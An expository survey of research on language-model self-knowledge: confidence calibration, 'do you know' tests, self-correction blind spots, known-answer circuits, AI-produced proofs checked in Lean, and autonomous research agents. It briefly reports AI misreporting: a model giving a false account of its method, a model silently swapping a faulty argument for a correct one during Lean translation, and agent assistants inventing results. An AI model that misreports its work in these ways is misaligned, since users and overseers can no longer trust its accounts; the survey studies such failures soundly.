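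GPT-4o could state the rule and, when asked, could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but it didn't use this knowledge when choosing a word to complete the poem. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) allows for such cases by treating control as one condition of understanding. A model may contain a sound mechanism for a task and still give a wrong answer, because it doesn't use the mechanism or because competing mechanisms outweigh it. On this view, GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme was incomplete, but calling it an "illusion" is too strong.

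If the knowledge is present but unused, training or a change of procedure should be able to help. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) trained models so that what they tend to write agrees better with what they accept as valid. The method corrects for how common a response is, because a model may write one valid answer more often than another even when it accepts both. It raised the correlation between what models write and what they accept by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, and the models also got better at generating. *Think with Skills* (2026) addresses a similar gap in AI agents, which often fail to turn expert advice in ordinary language into steps for the task at hand. It has the agent rewrite the advice as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, before acting on it.

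Asking a model to define a legal term reveals little about whether it can apply the term to a stack of contracts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* suggests more useful tests that don't require access to the model's internals. A user can give the model hard cases it is unlikely to have seen, reword them in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and then change a detail that should affect it.

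## Whether a model knows when it is wrong

GPT-4o broke the rhyme scheme it had just defined, then answered correctly that its word did not rhyme. A warning before it gave the word, or a correction straight after, would have been more useful to the reader of the poem. To give a warning, a model has to judge how likely it is to be right, and to make a correction, it has to notice an error it has already written.

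### What a confidence score can tell a user

If a model gives a confidence percentage with each answer, the percentages are well calibrated when they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

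A model can be calibrated without being sensitive, or the reverse. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check. If it states 30% for every right answer and 20% for every wrong one, its percentages are much too low, but the user can still use them to identify every mistake. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, whereas a score with no sensitivity carries no information.

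Small models often fail on both counts. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored them with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

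where $p_i$ is the stated confidence in an answer and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 95% confidence adds almost nothing to the sum if it is right, but 0.9 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence. Two models beat the human tester.

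The result also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Kadavath and colleagues found well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions in 2022, but that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that a model computes this stated confidence while it produces the answer, caches it near the answer and retrieves it when asked. That would make it similar to the cached trace behind source reports. But the same paper also cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence were orthogonal in the activations, so a model could contain useful information about its accuracy and still state a number that doesn't reflect it.

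### Asking a question and asking whether the model knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test. They asked a model a trivia question, such as which city David Soul comes from, and asked in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, so that the model could not look at its answer and approve it.

A model that gets 93% of the questions right can match its "yes" or "no" to whether it was right 93% of the time by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore used the same measure as Ranjan and colleagues instead of that percentage, $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$. The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer to questions it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says so for questions it gets wrong. A model that says "I know" for 80% of its right answers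 and 40% of its wrong ones scores $0.84 - (-0.25) \approx 1.1$. Park and colleagues describe a score of about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

The table shows some of their results on the TriviaQA question set. The two "yes" columns follow from other percentages in the paper.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Said yes when right | Said yes when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
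| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

When asked whether they knew the answer, all three commercial models were right about their own accuracy less often than if they had always said yes. Their replies were still somewhat informative, because they said yes more often when they were right. But GPT 5.2 said it knew the answer to about three-quarters of the questions it got wrong. A "no" was also unreliable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82% of the questions it said it didn't know the answer to.

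### Training a model to know what it knows

The last row of the table shows the effect of a training method that Park and colleagues developed. They make copies of a model, add a little random noise to each copy's weights, and test every copy on pairs of questions. A copy earns two points for a right answer that it said it knew, none for a wrong answer that it said it knew, and one for any answer that it said it did not know. The researchers then shift the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well, and repeat the process. They reward right answers as well as accurate self-assessment because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by giving wrong answers on purpose and saying that it knew nothing.

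Training raised $d'$ to between 0.89 and 1.02 in all five small models. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell by one percentage point, so the model had not simply learned more trivia. The improvement also carried over to a prompt that the researchers had not used in training, an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Under this prompt, the 3B model chose appropriately between answering and abstaining 78% of the time, up from 60% before training.

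A model could achieve much of this by answering yes whenever the names in a question are familiar. To rule this out, Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events and then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia only. On the fictional questions, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was using its internal state.

This control has two weaknesses. The researchers taught the model half of the fictional questions and answers, and it then got about half of the questions right. If those were largely the same questions, it could have done well by recognising the ones it had seen. The published figures also imply that the model hardly ever said yes to a fictional question. Its replies matched whether it answered correctly 48.97% of the time, and always saying no would have matched 48.91% of the time. A score of 0.65 that depends on so few yes replies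 could easily be due to chance.

### Confidence inferred from choices

A model is trained on many examples of people claiming to be sure or unsure, and it can imitate them without using any information about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids asking models how confident they are by borrowing from experiments in which an animal can skip a trial when it is uncertain.

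In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The conversation includes a record of the teammate's earlier performance. A model that can judge its own chances should keep the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to the teammate.

Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could compare each choice with whether the model had been right before. He also controlled for features that make a question look hard to anyone, such as length and topic. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the strongest remaining correlation was only 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better.

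The correlation was stronger when Ackerman compared the choices with the models' earlier uncertainty rather than their accuracy. He measured uncertainty by how widely a model had spread its probability over the multiple-choice options, and the best model's correlation was close to 0.5. This is a fairer test of self-knowledge, because a model can be confidently wrong and still make choices that match its confidence. These final probabilities aren't available to the model when it chooses, but an earlier internal signal that produces them may be.

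Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. They may have had a usable confidence signal but also a tendency, learned in later training, to answer questions themselves. A low score in the game therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the signal.

In Ackerman's second game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would say and then say something else. As a baseline, Ackerman measured how often models changed their answers when told that their response had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers modestly more often when told they were wrong, and none of the other explanations he tested accounted for the GPT models' results.

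Even a limited signal can be useful for choosing which questions a model answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), when models answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about, those with more informative confidence gained more accuracy (rank correlation 0.80). However, their final accuracy depended mainly on their initial accuracy.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

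Claude 3.5 Haiku answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers invented. Anthropic traced the difference to a circuit that is on by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates features for known people and things, which suppress this circuit and let the model answer. The arrangement resembles the gate features that make Gemma deny having an injected thought.

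The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. Haiku then answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same misfire can happen without any intervention if the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. When the features are active enough to suppress the default refusal, the model produces the most plausible continuation, and a famous paper in Karpathy's field is a plausible guess.

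The circuit therefore responds to whether a name is familiar, but the user needs to know whether the model has the particular fact. Familiarity is often a good guide, because a model that has read a lot about someone usually knows the basic facts, but it fails for obscure facts about famous people. People use similar shortcuts. Park and colleagues note that someone may report low confidence in a question because it looks difficult, regardless of what they know about the subject.

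The account is incomplete. The researchers had to activate the features well beyond their normal levels to get these effects, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Other parts of the model presumably contribute to the decision.

### The same error in two places

After a model writes a wrong answer, it can reread the answer and check it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies that found models do this badly. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that when models revised their answers without outside help, their accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models could correct an error once shown where it was, but could not find it themselves.

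These studies leave open whether a model fails to correct an error because it can't recognise it or because it doesn't look for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two possibilities by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the error is the answer 3. Tsui put it in the reply by prefilling, the technique that Lindsey used to make a model say "bread". The model corrected the 3 in the user's message but ended its turn without correcting the 3 in its own reply.

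Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model output. He defines the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is how often the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own output, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is how often it does so when the error is in the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own output, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without trained reasoning was 64.5%. This means that they lost nearly two-thirds of the accuracy they had with the user's errors. It doesn't mean that they missed 64.5% of all their errors. The blind spot was smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 41.4%.

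Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output and let the model continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors, and often used it once a single word was added. These figures all come from responses that contained an error, so they don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

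Tsui planted errors instead of using the models' own so that he could choose ones a model is able to recognise, but this makes the blind spot look more important than it may be in practice. He also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When he presented these mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest, whoever they were attributed to, since a model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance is likely to accept the same answer from someone else.

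### An identical claim with a different label

When Tsui moved an error from the model's reply to the user's message, he changed both its label and its position in the conversation. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the label. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a block of the model's own earlier reasoning, then added an exact copy labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. In every version, they gave the model the same instruction to audit its reasoning and to identify and correct any wrong result.

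The table shows how often five of the models explicitly rejected the claim in mathematics problems. The researchers added no copy for the first column. They generally used 30 problems per model, all problems where the model had failed to reject the claim without the audit instruction.

| Model | No copy | User's message | Calculator | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
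| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one label produced a significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. System memory usually worked best in mathematics, while a user's message worked best in logic puzzles.

Copying the claim also draws attention to it, and that alone could explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5 72B. A copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by 6.7 percentage points, which was not significant. A copy in a plain wrapper with no role, such as a pair of brackets, raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. So part of the improvement came from marking the claim off from the surrounding text, and the rest came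 from the label. Part of the label's effect may depend on the word "memory" itself, since a nonsense word in the same position worked less well.

General warnings didn't help much. When the researchers told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim in 3% of cases, fewer than with the ordinary audit instruction. Chen and colleagues think that the model lacks a way to single out and reject a claim in its own reasoning, and that an outside label gives it something to refer to.

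Chen and colleagues count whether the model *names* the error, whereas Tsui counts whether it reaches the right answer. In many of the cases they scored as failures, the model recalculated without saying so and got the right final answer. When they scored only the final answers, changing the label made no significant difference. Much of what they call an illusion is therefore a failure to report a correction. This matters little to a user who sees only the final answer, but someone reading the reasoning would see a false claim followed by a right answer, with no explanation of the change.

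In another test, the label did seem to affect the answer. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong claim in problems that Qwen had solved correctly. Its final answer adopted the claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or the system's memory. An instruction to treat the memory as true without checking it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

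Chen and colleagues also argue that the label matters more than the word "Wait". When they put the claim in a user's message, it generally worked at least as well without "Wait" in front. But Tsui added the word to the model's own output, where it was the only change. Tsui's measurements suggest that both experiments are right. He found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the user's text from the model's, and shifting two small models' activations along it towards the user's side made them correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

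### Checking a sum without redoing it

A model can miss an error in a sum that it can do correctly. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions to arithmetic problems and asked whether each solution was valid. In one solution, the working contains 5 + 8 = 16, but the conclusion is that Jane has 13 apples. The models judged 60–99% of such cases correctly. They did much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both places, so that the conclusion was also 16 apples. Qwen2.5 1.5B was right only 12% of the time on these, although all four models could do the sums correctly.

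Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to attention heads that compare the digits in the working with the digits in the conclusion. When the digits match, the model tends to accept the solution. The researchers copied the activity of six of these heads from a solution where the digits didn't match into one where they matched but were wrong. Qwen then detected many more of the errors, but copying the activity of six random heads did not have this effect.

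The models did not use the correct sum in this check because they computed it too late. The comparison takes place in the middle layers, but a simple classifier could read the correct result only from activations in the higher layers. To make the result available earlier, the researchers copied activations from layer 22 at one digit into layer 1 at the next. This improved Qwen's accuracy on the matching errors by around 81%, with little loss on the others.

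Writing the sum out again should help, as writing down a middle step does, because it would give the heads that compare digits a correct number to compare. But the study covers only small models and single-digit addition, and a larger model may check arithmetic in other ways.

### Missing ability, missing practice and the wrong label

Models had the ability to see most of Tsui's planted errors, because they corrected the same errors in a user's message. A lack of ability is a more plausible explanation for the mistakes that models make naturally, few of which they recognised in either their own output or a user's message. Bertolazzi and colleagues' models are an intermediate case. They could compute the correct sum and carry out a check, but the sum had no route to the check, so they could not validate the solution in a single pass.

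Tsui's explanation is that models have had too little practice at correcting themselves. He counted words such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in the example responses that developers use to train models. The median response contained none in the five ordinary collections he examined, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two collections of reasoning written by other models. People who write or choose these ordinary responses prefer clean ones, so those collections contain few examples of someone making a mistake and then taking it back.

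He tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, but the improvement showed up on mathematical tests, so the model probably hadn't just learned more mathematics. This is good evidence that training can fix much of the problem, but weaker evidence that the particular ingredient was responsible, because such examples also teach a model to work through a problem at length. A model can also have a small blind spot and still fail to correct most errors. On the hardest problems, the trained Llama reached the right answer after 30% of the user's errors and 23% of its own.

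The label and the lack of practice are compatible explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest that labels matter because training rewards a model for responding to users and tools, and seldom for responding to its own thoughts. If so, training is the reason the label determines whether a model treats a claim as something to check. They have not found the internal mechanism, though. A classifier trained on the final layer's activations could not predict which claims a model would correct.

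### Models trained to reason

Models trained to reason before answering had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from the user's. When he put an error in the output of several of these models, the word they most often wrote next was a correction such as "Wait". Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without written reasoning, recovered from errors in its own output and reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the 4.5% to 79.3%.

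Chen and colleagues' results are less uniform. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label. With its reasoning on, Qwen3-30B named the error in only 53% of cases when the error appeared in its own earlier reasoning, and in 83% when a copy came from the system's memory. A model may recover from an error as it reasons but later fail to identify the false claim in a block of text it treats as finished.

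Reasoning also seems to make models' confidence more accurate. In *ConfidenceBench*, more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, although newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. But Ackerman found that after reasoning, models tended to give nearly all their probability to one option. The final probabilities then no longer showed how uncertain the models had been before they settled on an answer, so they would have been of little use as a warning.

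A user can paste an important answer into a new conversation and ask the model to check it, so that the model reads its own words as someone else's. Systems in which one model passes its output to another do this automatically, and Tsui suggests that they may partly avoid the blind spot. The gain could be small, because the models he tested caught few of their natural mistakes this way. Models can also find faults that aren't there, as they often did when asked to judge correct definitions of software terms.

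## Whether models with poor self-insight can still reason to new results

In February 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *Dwarkesh's Question*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure.

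A model may fail to make discoveries for reasons other than not knowing how it reached its answers or whether they are right. The essayist Gwern suggests two in *LLM Daydreaming*. The first is that a model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern knows of no person with comparable amnesia who produced major new work. The second is that a model thinks only when given a task, whereas people's minds keep making connections while they wander.

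Gwern suggests a program that picks two stored facts at random and asks a model for a link between them. The program then uses a second prompt to rate the link for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and stores the good ones. This would be expensive, because $n$ facts make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 500 billion for a million facts, and nearly all of them yield nothing useful. Gwern roughly estimates that such daydreaming would make a model at most 20 times as expensive to use.

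The program would need a way to recognise good links, which Gwern expects to be easier than producing them. It would not need information about how the model found each link.

### Discoveries in mathematics

Patel's premise no longer holds in mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected and slightly smaller version of the set.

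Models have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In May 2026 OpenAI shared a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points a unit distance apart. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from Astra. Scientific American reported that the key step in one Astra result combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, and was less novel than it first appeared. Still, combining two published ideas into a new theorem is very close to what Patel was asking for. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

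Results on a fixed set of problems are more modest. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 of Erdős's open problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, but that count includes solutions found with larger budgets and solutions by anyone, human or machine.

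Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

### What outsiders have been able to verify

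Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The table shows the status of OpenAI's main claims in November 2026, as reported by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) and the Bulgarian site Dir.bg (2026).

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" (8 September) | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the written one |
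| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | Lean versions exist for about 42% of the main results; OpenAI has withdrawn 3 manuscripts and revised 14 |
| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and disproof of an assumed limit on the speed of algorithms (26 October) | Written proofs and Lean versions are public, but experts still have to review them |
| Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically (26 October) | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it |

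The three withdrawals came a day after the release. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

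Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. These failures would also be the best evidence about the model's self-insight. The 372 families amount to about 9% of 4,000 problems, although a family is not quite the same as a problem. The successes alone don't show whether the model could tell which of its attempts had worked, which would be a useful kind of self-knowledge, or whether it wrote up thousands of failures with equal confidence and something else had to pick out the successes.

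Another model's assessment doesn't settle whether a proof is right. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the response described it as "a serious hallucination". That assessment may be right, but models also report faults in correct work.

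### Checking a proof without knowing its history

A proof can be checked by whether each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of how the model found it. In Epoch AI's test, people first settle a formal statement of the problem. The model then submits a proof, and a program called Comparator accepts it only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's step-by-step check. The model could give a false account of its method, as Haiku did for 36 + 59, and the theorem would still be true.

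The checker also helps while the model is working. Models often overlook errors in their own output, but Lean rejects faulty steps. The model in Epoch's test can use Lean and keep trying until it runs out of time or money.

A simple calculation shows how much a checker can make up for poor self-insight. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of being right, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one correct proof in $n$ attempts is

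$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 87%. If one does, a checker will find the correct proof even if the model can't tell which one it is. Without a checker or any judgment of its own, the model can only pick an attempt at random, and it will be right 2% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, since a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time.

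People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. In Epoch's test, Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, reviewed the statements that software had translated into Lean.

### A checked proof and a different explanation

Lean's approval of a theorem doesn't extend to the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a faulty proof that

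$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. Lean accepted the result, but only because the model had replaced the argument with one that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

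Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$ because its bound comes from summing a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

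The paper and the code are two proofs of the same theorem, which is different from a model's report on its own thinking. But the practical result is similar to Haiku's sum, because the answer is right while the explanation given with it describes a different method. A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the equations can blow up, but she has to check the lemma with $m+4$ derivatives herself before reusing it.

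When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to compare the lemma with the code, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. It could read both versions, so it did not need any memory of writing a proof.

### Research without a proof checker

Most research can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data has drifted from the kind of data a model was built on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

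They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Poor engineering did not explain the scores, since the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environment when it crashed. Both authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

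### Whether poor self-assessment was a cause

A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed each of the agents' drafts. In fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. In its final review of the detector paper, it also objected, as Nguyen did, that the failure of six hand-designed measures doesn't show that nothing would work.

The system had produced the right criticism, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a new approach. They treated the serious and minor objections in the reviews as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

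Poor self-assessment probably contributed. The internal reviews mostly said "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts, and Kirgis and colleagues think the agents might have changed direction if the grades had been harsher. The agents also misjudged what they could do in the time available. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

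Even if the grades were somewhat generous, fifteen rounds without an acceptance should have made a researcher reconsider. The larger failure was in responding to the assessment. The study also doesn't show how good the assessment was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

The agents did better at catching factual errors. Their assistants made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Invented results can be checked against logs, which don't show whether a research question is worth another four days.

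Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which may have affected how they interpreted the failures.

### What the comparison leaves open

The two cases differ in too many other ways to conclude that models succeed where a checker makes up for their poor self-insight and fail where none exists. OpenAI's unreleased model may be more capable than Opus 4.8. OpenAI also posed thousands of problems and published the successes, while Kirgis and colleagues chose two questions and reported both failures. Finally, it is clear exactly what would settle a conjecture, whereas the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

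The accounts of OpenAI's results also don't report any measure of its model's self-insight. The nearest evidence is from Zhou and colleagues' tests in the same month, in which GPT-6.1-sol seldom named the suggestions that had changed its answers. The model that wrote the proofs may or may not be better at this. OpenAI's results are strong evidence that a model can reach new theorems without anyone having to trust what it says about itself, but weaker evidence that good self-insight would add nothing.

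Testing this would require changing a model's self-insight without changing its ability, and none of the studies discussed here does that. Park and colleagues' training comes close, but it also rewards right answers. Researchers could train a copy of a research agent only to grade its own drafts more accurately, check that it still solves ordinary problems as well as the original, and give both the same open questions. If poor self-insight holds models back mainly where nothing else catches their mistakes, the trained copy should do better than the original on questions like those of Kirgis and colleagues, and about the same on proofs that Lean can check.
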